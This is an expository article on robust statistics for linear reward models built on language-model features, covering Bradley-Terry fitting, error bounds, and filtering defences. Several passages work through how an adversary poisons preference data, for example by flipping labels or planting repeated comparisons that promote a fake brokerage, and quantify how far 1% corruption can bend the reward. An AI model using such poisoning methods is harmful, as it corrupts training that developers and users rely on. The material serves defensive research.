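# High-dimensional robust statistics for reward models that are linear in learned features

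## Linear reward models on language-model features, and how their data can be corrupted

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high scores. The last step uses these scores in place of human judgments, so errors in the reward model can carry over to the policy.

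The preference data consists of comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. A data set may hold tens of thousands of these from people the developer has never met, some of whom may be hostile or may submit their own text to steer the result. Robust statistics is the study of estimation when a small fraction of the data is bad in unpredictable ways. Its high-dimensional branch deals with data points that have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, as they do when a developer fits a reward to a language model's internal features.

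### From comparisons to a logistic regression

The standard model of a comparison is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each item i a latent strength pᵢ > 0 and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the item's reward, turns this probability into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

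*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead.) The model therefore already allows for honest disagreement, and annotators will split over two responses of nearly equal reward even when no one has corrupted the data.

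The same paper points to a difficulty with using the model for language. A public arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, which is plenty for estimating the strength of each. But in reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, and the developer also needs scores for responses nobody has compared yet. The remedy, which dates to Springall in 1973, is to describe each item by numerical features and make the reward a weighted sum of them.

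Let φ be the feature vector of a response to its prompt, a list of d numbers, and let the reward be θ·φ, where θ is the reward parameter. For each comparison take the feature difference x, the first response's features minus the second's, and record the label y = +1 if the annotator preferred the first response and y = −1 otherwise. Then

P(first response preferred) = σ(θ·x).

This is an ordinary logistic regression with no intercept. Any feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels in x. Fitting means choosing the θ that maximises the average log-likelihood of the n labels,

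L(θ) = (1/n) [log σ(y₁ θ·x₁) + … + log σ(yₙ θ·xₙ)],

and since L is concave there are no false peaks to get stuck on. The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so comparison i contributes the gradient

gᵢ(θ) = σ(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

The vector yᵢxᵢ points from the rejected response's features to the preferred one's. The factor in front is the probability that the current θ assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. If θ·x = 2, the model gives the first response an 88% chance of being preferred, so the comparison has weight 0.12 if the annotator chose that response and 0.88 if they chose the other.

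This factor is about one half when the two scores are close, and it approaches one when the model ranks a pair confidently and the label disagrees. A flipped label on an easy comparison therefore gets a weight near one, so maximum likelihood gives the most weight to the labels that the model gives most reason to doubt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is slightly off in describing the factor as a form of hard-example mining, with the largest gradients on pairs whose scores are close.

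### Where the features come from

A transformer language model turns text into a sequence of vectors, called hidden states, one per token at each layer. The usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the response and applies a small linear head to it to produce the score. The weights of that head are θ and the hidden state is φ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use the same setup for their theory in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They remove the last layer of a pretrained model, treat the rest as a known and fixed φ, and estimate θ. They acknowledge in a footnote that φ can be trained further during reward learning in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and say that they fix it to keep the analysis simple.

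With the body of the network (the backbone) frozen, each response needs only one pass through it, and one can store the resulting vectors and do everything afterwards without a GPU. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Reusing Embeddings* because it takes less computation. They stored 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma 2B, with ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts, and trained small reward models on 500 to 10,000 annotated pairs. At 10,000 pairs, a three-layer network took 28 seconds on a CPU and a tree-based model took 8 seconds, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself with a low-rank method took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The small models performed about as well as the fine-tuned one on the "harmless" half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They did worse on the "helpful" half, where the fine-tuned model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

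Those heads were nonlinear. The evidence on how much a strictly linear head can extract is mixed. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that hidden states linearly encode information about whether a chain of reasoning is correct. The signal for human preference can be weak. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, froze a 2.6-billion-parameter model and found that a linear probe picked the preferred HH-RLHF reply 61.5% of the time, against 64.9% for a small nonlinear network. That gap of about three points comes from a small model and from data that later dataset builders consider poor in quality.

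The feature dimension d is the width of the hidden state, which is 2,048 in Gemma 2B, 4,096 in models of around eight billion parameters such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. The number of comparisons n varies much more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 human-annotated comparisons, each judged by three to five people. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, used 26 million pairs, curated largely by language models under human guidance. A purely human data set thus often supplies only ten or twenty comparisons per feature dimension.

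### Which current reward models fit this description

Most reward models that developers now use to train policies do not fit this setting, which requires that the features stay fixed while the comparisons are in use and that the reward is linear in them.

| Kind of reward model | Features fixed | Reward linear in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head or probe on a frozen backbone | yes | yes |
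| Small network or trees on stored embeddings | yes | no |
| Linear head on a fine-tuned backbone | no | yes, in the final features |
| Classifier that reads both responses together | no | no |
| Generative reward model | no | no |

Only the first row is covered in full. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) belongs in that row. At each layer, it fits a logistic regression to the difference between the final-token states of the chosen and rejected responses, but it uses the regression to study models, not as a reward for training them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) belongs there in part. It learns shared features from many people and gives each person a weight vector, so fitting a new person is a linear problem once the features are learned. The second row includes Sun and colleagues' stored-embedding models and *Limited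 Preference Data?* (2025), which trains a small network on real and synthetic embeddings. Methods that only clean the feature vectors can still apply to the second-row models, but guarantees about θ cannot, because these models have no single θ.

Most production systems fall in the third row. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains the language backbone of Qwen3.5-9B together with its reward head. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) starts from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B and trains two models, one that scores each response separately and one that compares two responses and picks the better one. The separate scores guide reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, takes its reward from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. One can freeze such a backbone afterwards and refit the head robustly, but if the backbone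 was trained on corrupted comparisons, the adversary has already influenced the features.

Generative reward models write a verdict in text, often after some reasoning, and have no θ. Sources disagree on whether they are displacing scalar models. Lambert reports that they trail scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, and the Skywork paper reports that its scalar models beat them, but Wang and colleagues got better results from generative models than from scalar ones trained on the same data. Research effort has shifted toward generative models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own generative model with one scalar baseline and six generative ones, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains policies directly against generative judges.

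The linear case is worth studying because it is the one with proofs. It also describes the last layer of the scalar reward models still in use.

### Two kinds of corruption

An adversary controls a fraction ε of the comparisons. In label corruption, the adversary changes which response is marked as preferred but leaves the text unchanged. Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach with vinegar for a stronger cleaner. One response warns that the mixture releases chlorine gas, the other recommends mixing equal parts, and the annotator prefers the warning. The adversary switches the mark, so in the notation above, y changes sign and x stays the same.

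In full corruption, the adversary sees all the data and then replaces whole comparisons, including both responses and the label. To promote an invented brokerage, for example, an adversary could submit a request to summarise a news story and give the same competent summary as both responses, but add twenty repetitions of a sentence praising the firm to the end of one and label that one as preferred. The shared summary largely cancels when the features are subtracted, so x points almost entirely in the direction in which the praise shifts the features.

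*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this second adversary as an attacker who inspects the data set and then arbitrarily modifies up to εn of its entries, including both features and feedback. The paper calls this Huber contamination. Statisticians more often use that name for a weaker adversary, whose bad points come from a fixed distribution chosen without seeing the sample, so comparing guarantees requires checking which definition each one uses.

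Ordinary annotation noise should not count toward ε, which covers only the corruption that remains after accounting for chance disagreement. In their embedding experiments, Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to about 45%, making mistakes more likely when two responses were close in value. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for roughly this kind of error.

The fraction of data that is corrupted also depends on whether one counts responses, comparisons or annotators. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of responses. When nine responses are ranked, one planted response appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, and a dishonest annotator controls all 36. Having several annotators judge each comparison gives some protection against flipped labels. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and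 colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped comparisons where even those diverged widely. Using several annotators does little against someone who writes the responses, because honest annotators may prefer the planted one.

### Covariance, and two ways to measure error

Putting the two responses in each comparison in random order gives the feature differences x a mean μ of zero. This doesn't affect the likelihood, because swapping the responses changes x to −x and y to −y, which leaves the likelihood the same. The covariance is then the d-by-d matrix Σ = E[x xᵀ], and the variance along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ scales without rotating, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance in any direction.

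Features are sub-Gaussian if their projection on every direction has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. That is, for every unit vector v and every t > 0, the probability that |v·(x − μ)| exceeds t·s is at most 2e^(−t²/2), where μ is the mean of the features and s is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation along v. This condition limits the projection on each direction separately, so the whole vector can still be long. A vector with 4,096 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 has length close to √4,096 = 64, although its projection on any direction fixed in advance is usually between −2 and 2.

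An estimate θ̂ can miss θ in two senses. The raw error is the plain distance ‖θ̂ − θ‖. The whitened error is

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)),

which is the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over comparisons like those in the data. The name comes from whitening, the change of coordinates from x to Σ^(−1/2)x, after which the variance is 1 in every direction. In those coordinates the parameter becomes Σ^(1/2)θ and the whitened error is a plain distance. Zhu and colleagues state their bounds in this norm, using the covariance of the sample.

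Raw error in the weights can differ greatly from the error it causes in reward differences. Along a direction with variance 0.0001, a raw error of 1 shifts a typical reward difference by only 0.01. Language-model features vary far more in some directions than in others, so a result in one norm gives little information about the other without the eigenvalues of the feature covariance.

### What one comparison can do to the fit

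The weight σ(−y θ·x) is below 1, so a comparison's gradient g is always shorter than its feature difference x, or ‖g‖ < ‖x‖. Flipping the label changes the comparison's contribution from σ(−y θ·x) y x to −σ(y θ·x) y x. The two weights add to 1, so the change is exactly −y x for any θ. An adversary who flips labels can therefore change the gradient only along feature differences in the honest data, and each flip changes it by exactly the length of that difference. An adversary who chooses the responses chooses x, and so controls both the direction of the contribution and the limit on its size.

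The running example has d = 4,096, n = 100,000 and ε = 1%, so 1,000 comparisons are corrupted. If the features are normally distributed in whitened coordinates and the true θ has length 1, honest annotators choose the better response about 67% of the time. The figures that follow are calculations for this idealised case, not published results, and they ignore sampling error.

Suppose the first adversary flips the 1,000 labels that most support the true θ. The projections of those examples on θ average about 2.9, so the flips shift the average gradient by 0.01 × 2.9 = 0.029. The fitted weight along the true direction drops from 1 to roughly 0.82, so the reward is weaker but still points in the right direction.

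Suppose the second adversary replaces 1,000 comparisons with copies of a single one, whose feature difference lies along θ with length 64 and whose label marks the worse response as preferred. At θ̂ = 0 every comparison has weight one half, so the copies contribute 0.01 × 64 × ½ = 0.32 to the gradient of the average log-likelihood, in the direction of −θ. The uncorrupted comparisons contribute about 0.20 in the opposite direction. Because the log-likelihood is concave, its maximum must lie on the −θ side of zero. The fitted weight along θ is about −0.01, so corrupting 1% of the comparisons is enough to slightly reverse the learned preference.

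Real adversaries have less freedom than that, because they must find two texts whose features differ in the desired way. Many backbones also normalise the final hidden state, which limits the raw length of x, and Zhu and colleagues assume such a limit. But whitening loosens this limit, because it turns a modest raw difference along a low-variance direction into a very long vector.

Each planted vector in the example is as long as an ordinary feature difference, so a check on length would not catch any of the 1,000. But together they raise the variance along θ from 1 to about 42. To avoid this visible increase, an adversary has to use shorter vectors or spread them over many directions, which reduces the effect of each one.

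## How the achievable error depends on dimension and sample size

A fitted reward parameter is the θ at which the gradients gᵢ(θ) average to zero, so an adversary moves the fit by moving that average. The sharpest results in robust statistics are for this kind of problem, called robust mean estimation. A statistician tries to recover the mean μ of a d-dimensional distribution from n points, εn of which an adversary has replaced. Suppose for now that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction, as whitened features do, so that errors are in units of one standard deviation.

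Without an adversary, the plain average differs from μ in each coordinate by a random error with variance 1/n. The squared errors add up over d coordinates, so the average is about √(d/n) from μ. In the running example (d = 4,096 and n = 100,000), this distance is 0.20 and hardly varies from one sample to the next. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, 2023) takes as its benchmark the standard inequality for normal data, which puts the error below √(d/n) + √(2 log(1/p)/n) with probability 1 − p. For p = 1%, the second term adds only 0.01.

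An adversary adds a bias to this sampling error. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the sampling error but doesn't remove the bias, because the fraction of corrupted comparisons stays the same. The size of the bias depends on ε, on what the statistician can assume about the clean data and, for many methods, on d.

### A bias that no method can avoid

Even in one dimension, with unlimited data, some bias of order ε must remain. Let p be the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1, and let q be the same density with mean a. If the clean data comes from p, the adversary adds points where q exceeds p, in proportion to the excess. If the clean data comes from q, the adversary adds points where p exceeds q. The density of the whole data set is then the same in both cases:

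(1 − ε) · max(p, q).

The adversary can do this with a fraction ε of the total points when the area by which q exceeds p equals ε/(1 − ε). For two normal densities that area is about 0.4a when a is small, so a is about 2.5ε. No procedure can tell the two cases apart, so any estimate is at least a/2 from the truth in one of them. The unavoidable bias is therefore about 1.25ε, or 0.013 when ε = 1%.

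*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this argument to prove a lower bound of order ε in every dimension, since the adversary can place the shift along any single direction. The bound holds even for the weaker adversary, who adds points without seeing the sample. An adversary who replaces uncorrupted points can roughly double the bias.

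Weaker assumptions about the clean data raise the lowest achievable error, because the adversary can also delete the honest points furthest from the mean. In sub-Gaussian data, a fraction ε of the points can lie about √log(1/ε) from the mean, up to a constant, and contribute ε√log(1/ε) to it. Once the adversary deletes them, the statistician can't tell from the remaining data whether they existed. If the statistician knows only that the variance is bounded, the same fraction can lie as far out as 1/√ε, because that adds ε · (1/ε) = 1 to the variance. Deleting those points moves the mean by ε/√ε = √ε. At ε = 1%, the two lower bounds on the error are about 0.02 and 0.10, ignoring constants.

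### How simple estimators lose a factor of √d

The bias of the plain average is unbounded, because a single corrupted point at distance R moves it by R/n and the adversary chooses R. Deleting unusually long vectors before averaging misses corrupted points of ordinary length, such as the planted comparisons. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) shows that with a cutoff of 2√d, corrupted points at distance √d, all in the same direction, still move the average by ε√d. This shift is 0.64 in the running example but would be only 0.02 with d = 4, so deleting long vectors works well enough in low dimensions.

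The median is the classical estimator in one dimension, where it achieves the best possible error. If the adversary adds a fraction ε of points far to the right, the median of normal data moves by about 1.25ε, which matches the lower bound above. Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps every coordinate's error at that level. However, a point can be extreme in all its coordinates at once, so the same 1,000 corrupted points can shift all 4,096 medians. The total error is then of order ε√d again.

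The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have an error of about ε√d when a fraction ε of the data in d dimensions is corrupted. At the geometric median, the unit vectors towards the data points average to zero. Corrupted points far away in one direction shift this average by about ε. Uncorrupted points are about √d away, so moving the candidate point a distance a from the true mean changes each of their unit vectors by only about a/√d. The two effects cancel when a is about ε√d.

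Tukey's median avoids the factor by checking every direction, not just d of them. Roughly, it is the point μ̂ that minimizes the largest distance, over all directions, between its projection and the median of the projected data. The true mean μ is within order ε of that median in every direction, so μ̂ must be too. In the direction from μ to μ̂, both points are therefore within order ε of the same median, so the distance between them is at most order ε.

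Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute in general. The version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse estimates the mean along a number of directions that is exponential in d, then combines the estimates in a linear program. Its running time grows with 2^d, which has more than 1,200 digits when d = 4,096.

### What changed in 2016

For decades, the choice was between an error of order ε√d and a running time exponential in d, until two papers ended this trade-off in 2016. Lai, Rao and Vempala reached an error of order ε√log d in polynomial time. Their method, as described in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025), down-weights distant points and takes a weighted average in the half of the directions with the least variance. It then repeats the process on the other half until one or two dimensions remain. Diakonikolas, Kamath,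 Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart removed the dependence on d and reached an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for normal data.

Both papers rest on a link between the mean and the covariance. Suppose the corrupted points move the average by δ along some direction. They make up only a fraction ε of the data, so they must lie about δ/ε out in that direction on average, and they add at least

ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

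to the variance there. A shift of 0.64 adds 41, which is the jump from 1 to 42 in the planted-comparison attack above. A shift of 0.02 adds just 0.04. The adversary may scatter further bad points in random directions without adding much variance anywhere, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. A statistician can therefore leave such points in the data and look only for a direction with too much variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

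For this to work, the clean data must not show odd variances of its own once the adversary has deleted part of it. Diakonikolas and Kane express this requirement as stability. A clean data set is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every unit vector v and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points:

- the subset's average along v is within δ of v·μ;
- its average squared distance from v·μ along v is within δ²/ε of 1.

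Suppose an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a stable set, and the largest eigenvalue of the resulting covariance is at most 1 + λ. Then the average of all the points is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of μ. To see why, let D be the distance between the average of the remaining honest points and the average of the adversary's points. Along the line joining these averages, the honest points have variance of at least about 1 − δ²/ε, and the separation adds roughly εD² to the total variance. That total is at most 1 + λ, so D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The adversary's points shift the overall average by εD, which gives the bound.

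The remaining step is to find weights on the data under which no direction has excess variance, either by convex programming or by a filter. Sub-Gaussian data with known covariance is stable with δ of order ε√log(1/ε), so the final error has that order too. No method can do better for sub-Gaussian data in general. For exactly normal data the lower bound is only ε, but there is evidence that no algorithm with a feasible running time can remove the extra factor of √log(1/ε). Earlier work by Diakonikolas and others, which Dalalyan and Minasyan cite, proves this for polynomial-time algorithms that use the data only through averages of functions of single points. At ε = 1% the factor is 2.1, so it makes little difference here.

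Knowing the covariance matters much more. If a statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the variance of the uncorrupted data may be far below 1 along some direction, and the adversary can add variance of order 1 there without exceeding the limit. Shifting the mean by δ adds variance of about δ²/ε, so setting δ²/ε = 1 gives a hidden shift of √ε, or 0.10 when ε = 0.01.

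With light tails the lower bound is still near ε, so a smaller error than √ε is possible in principle. Until recently, though, √ε was also the best error reached in polynomial time for general sub-Gaussian data. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) reduced it to ε^(1−1/m), where m is a parameter of the algorithm, but the sample size must be polynomial in d^m. For m = 4 the bias would fall to about 0.03, but d⁴ is about 280 trillion, so the method is impractical at this dimension. The paper also points to lower bounds suggesting that a trade-off of this kind is close to the best possible.

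The table collects these biases. The figures leave out constants, and the sampling error of 0.20 comes on top in every row.

| Estimator | Clean data | Order of the bias | d = 4,096, ε = 1% | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | any | unbounded | unbounded | linear |
| Average after deleting long vectors | normal | ε√d | 0.64 | polynomial |
| Coordinate-wise median | normal | ε√d | 0.64 | polynomial |
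| Geometric median | normal | ε√d | 0.64 | polynomial |
| Tukey's median | normal | ε | 0.01 | exponential in d |
| Filter or convex program | sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | polynomial |
| Filter or convex program | bounded covariance only | √ε | 0.10 | polynomial |

### Forty-one million comparisons, or fewer

Theorems for the sub-Gaussian row usually require n to be at least of order d/ε². In the running example, this is 4,096/0.0001, or about 41 million comparisons. That is 410 times as many as the example has, and more than the 26 million largely machine-curated pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The bounded-covariance row requires about d/ε, or 410,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

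The condition n ≥ d/ε² is equivalent to √(d/n) ≤ ε, so it requires enough data to bring the sampling error down to the size of the unavoidable bias. Cleaner data lowers that bias, so matching it takes more comparisons, 4.1 billion when 0.1% are corrupted. With fewer comparisons, a robust method can still be useful, but its total error will be closer to √(d/n) than to ε.

Dalalyan and Minasyan prove this without the large-sample condition. Their estimator starts from the geometric median and repeatedly reweights the data to make the largest excess variance as small as possible. For normal data with known covariance it needs only n ≥ d (and at least ten points), and its root-mean-square error is at most

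10/(1 − 2ε − √(ε(1 − ε))) · (√(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε)).

For the running example, the bracket is 0.22 and the factor in front is 11.4, so the proved error bound is 2.5. Deleting all vectors longer than 2√d and averaging the rest is a cruder method, but a rough bound on its bias is about 1.3, which is better than the estimator's proved bound at this size. The estimator's true error is probably far smaller than 2.5. In Dalalyan and Minasyan's simulations, it did nearly as well as averaging only the clean points, though they tested no more than 20 dimensions.

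Anderson and Phillips tested the harder case where n is smaller than d or not much larger. On normal data with known covariance, several robust methods came close to the average of the clean points, but only after a change to the rule for detecting corruption. One published filter they examined starts removing points when the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance exceeds 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.14 at ε = 1%. With 100,000 clean normal points in 4,096 dimensions, that eigenvalue is already about (1 + √(d/n))² = 1.45 by chance, so the filter would delete clean points. To prevent this, they add a term of order √(d/n) to the threshold.

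A higher threshold lets the adversary cause a larger shift. As a rough calculation, suppose an adversary who sees the data picks the direction in which the clean sample varies least, where its variance is about (1 − √(d/n))² = 0.64. Corrupted points can then add about 0.81 before the total reaches the threshold of 1.45. Solving δ²/ε = 0.81 gives a shift of 0.09, which is four times the 0.02 in the table but less than half the sampling error. Anderson and Phillips mostly tested adversaries who only add points, but they report that deleting clean points causes a steady error that is hard to avoid.

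Another way to compare methods is to count how many corrupted points each can tolerate before the bias exceeds the sampling error. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy do this for two rates. A bias of order ε allows about √(dn) corrupted points, or 20,000 in the running example, and a bias of order √ε allows about d, or 4,096. The same calculation for the coordinate-wise median, whose bias is of order ε√d, gives about √n, or 316. The example's 1,000 corrupted comparisons are therefore too many for the coordinate-wise median but well below the limits for the other two rates.

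These comparisons use total distance, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Sampling error spreads over all 4,096 directions, and along any one direction fixed in advance it is only about 1/√n = 0.003. An adversary who wants the reward to favour an invented brokerage can put the whole bias in the single direction that best serves that aim. Along that direction, a bias of 0.02 is about seven times the sampling error, and a bias of 0.09 is nearly thirty times.

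### Replacing the dimension by the effective rank

So far every direction has had variance 1. In general, the squared sampling error is the sum of the variances divided by n, or Tr(Σ)/n. Let ‖Σ‖ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and let r = Tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ be the effective rank. The sampling error is then √‖Σ‖ · √(r/n). The effective rank lies between 1 and d and can be much smaller than d. If the 4,096 eigenvalues were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096, r would be about 8.9. The sampling error would be 0.009 instead of 0.20, and r/ε² would be 89,000 comparisons, fewer than the example already has.

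Robust methods can match this saving. With known covariance, Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator has an error of order

√‖Σ‖ · (√(r/n) + ε√log(1/ε)),

and they show that no estimator can beat the same expression with ε in place of the last term. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy reach that limit for normal data, with no condition on the sample size. Earlier proofs for Tukey-style medians cover the sphere with a finite set of directions, and the size of that set brings d back into the bound. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy instead add random noise to the projected data and average the resulting medians, which makes the median change smoothly from one direction to the next. Their estimator takes exponential time, so at 4,096 dimensions it shows what is possible but isn't something a developer could run.

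The covariance must also be estimated from corrupted data. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Covariance Estimation*, cap or trim extreme squared projections to get an error of order ‖Σ‖(√(r/n) + ε log(1/ε)) for sub-Gaussian data. If the data has only four well-behaved moments, √ε replaces ε log(1/ε). Their result needs n to be at least a constant multiple of the effective rank r, rather than of d, but they do not address computation. *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2022) gives an estimator that ordinary numerical methods can compute, with optimal error when the effective rank is small.

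These bounds all concern raw distance, which limits their use for a reward model. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy note that bounds in the Mahalanobis norm, the distance after whitening, necessarily depend on d. Whitening makes the effective rank equal to d again.

The whitened norm also determines the size of errors in the reward. Near the true θ, an error e in the average gradient moves the fitted parameter by roughly Σ⁻¹e, up to a constant, because the curvature of the log-likelihood is roughly proportional to Σ. The whitened error of θ̂ is then proportional to √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), the Mahalanobis norm of e. In the example with r = 8.9, the raw sampling error of 0.009 becomes 0.20 again in this norm. A direction with almost no variance contributes as much to the 0.20 as the direction with the most variance, so a developer can benefit from a low effective rank only by restricting what the fit may learn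 in the low-variance directions.

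## Filtering corrupted points before taking a mean

A filter deletes suspicious points until no direction has too much variance, then averages the rest. For a reward model, the points could be the vectors yx, which run from the rejected response's features to the preferred one's. Their average is twice the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ = 0, so protecting this average protects the first step of the fit. We again assume that clean points have variance 1 in every direction, which is roughly true of yx after whitening.

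Each round of the filter has four steps:

1. Centre the points by subtracting their average.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix and the eigenvector v that belongs to it.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared projection on v, delete the points with the highest scores and go back to step 1.

Diakonikolas and his five co-authors introduced the method in 2016. Their paper *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) made it usable, proved nearly tight bounds on the number of samples it needs, and tested it in hundreds of dimensions. In their code, step 4 measures each projection's distance from the median, finds the smallest cutoff beyond which there are clearly more points than a normal distribution would put there, and deletes every point past it.

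The 1,000 planted copies in the running example raise the largest eigenvalue to about 41.5, and the corresponding eigenvector v points almost exactly at them. After centring, the copies project onto v at about 63 and the clean points at between −5 and 5, so one round of filtering with any cutoff between the two groups removes all the copies and no clean points.

### Why a small eigenvalue certifies a small shift

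A more careful adversary would place corrupted points where they add less variance, so the filter's guarantee depends on how far they can move the average without making any eigenvalue large.

As explained above, a shift of δ adds variance of about δ²/ε. If the filter stops when the largest eigenvalue is L, and the clean variance in the direction of the shift is at least m, the corrupted points have room for a shift of at most

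δ² ≤ ε · (L − (1 − ε)m)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 1%, L = 1.14 and enough clean data that m = 1, the shift is at most 0.04. Diakonikolas and Kane call this kind of bound a certificate. A developer can compute L from the corrupted data without knowing which points are bad.

High variance doesn't always mean that the average has moved. Corrupted points in equal numbers on both sides of the average add variance without moving it, and the filter will delete them anyway. The bound also gets weaker if the clean variance m falls below 1, because the adversary can then add variance in that direction before the total looks unusual. Deleting points requires that the clean variance isn't far above 1, because otherwise a large projection would be poor evidence of corruption.

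### Deleting more bad points than good ones

Some clean points also have large projections on v, so the filter will delete some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this loss is small when the clean data has normal tails. If the variance along v exceeds 1 by more than a constant multiple of ε log(1/ε), some cutoff has at least four times as many points beyond it as their bound for clean data allows, and fewer than a third of those points are clean. The running example has only 1,000 corrupted points, so the filter deletes fewer than 500 clean ones over all its rounds.

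Such a cutoff must exist because a normal tail holds little variance. The most extreme 1% of normally distributed points lie more than 2.6 standard deviations from the mean and contribute only about 8.5% of the variance. If the corrupted points never outnumbered the clean tail by much at any cutoff, they couldn't contribute much more than a few times that amount.

Earlier algorithms deleted only points that were certainly corrupted, and according to Diakonikolas and Kane, their errors grow with the logarithm of the dimension. If the cutoff is far enough out to keep every clean point, the adversary can place corrupted points just inside it. Deleting a few clean points does less harm than keeping these corrupted ones, because it barely moves the mean of a stable set.

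When the clean data has bounded variance but unknown tails, there is no normal curve to compare it with, so Diakonikolas and Kane delete points at random instead. They score each of the εn points with the largest squared projections onto v by its squared projection, f, and score all other points zero. If the variance along v is too large, corrupted points account for at least half of the total score. Deleting each point with probability f divided by the largest f therefore removes, on average, at least as many corrupted points as clean ones.

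An unlucky run could still go wrong, but we can bound the probability using the number of points by which the current data differs from the original clean data. In the running example, this number starts at 2,000 because the adversary removed 1,000 clean points and added 1,000 of its own. The number never rises on average and can't go below zero, so the probability that it ever reaches 6,000 is at most one in three.

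A developer can randomly delete points using one draw for the whole data set or a separate draw for each point. A single draw sets a random cutoff, and the filter deletes every point that scores above it. With separate draws, the random variation averages out, so the chance of failure is exponentially small in εn. The developer can avoid randomness by lowering each point's weight in proportion to its score, which guarantees that the filter removes more weight from corrupted points than from clean ones. However, each round of reweighting may reduce only one weight to zero, so the running example could need 1,000 rounds.

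Diakonikolas and Kane report that reweighting tends to run about as slowly in practice as in its worst case, while random deletion usually finishes in a few rounds on real data. They also suggest that the single random cutoff may give better results because it is riskier. Since the number of errors can't rise on average, any chance of ending with more errors than the theory predicts comes with a chance of ending with fewer.

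### Scoring many directions at once

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) note in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that filtering along one eigenvector at a time can be slow, because an adversary who places corrupted points along d orthogonal directions can force about d rounds. Scoring points by their length covers every direction at once, but it misses groups of corrupted points whose length is ordinary. The paper's entropy score is a compromise between these two rules.

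Let λⱼ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of all the points, with eigenvectors vⱼ. Give each eigenvector a weight wⱼ proportional to e^(αλⱼ), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The score of a point x, with x̄ the average of all points, is then

τ(x) = w₁(v₁·(x − x̄))² + … + w_d(v_d·(x − x̄))².

With α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by d. As α grows without limit, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector, which gives the ordinary filter's score. Dong and colleagues derive the weights by maximising α times the weighted average of the eigenvalues plus the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The name comes from this entropy, which physicists also use for quantum states.

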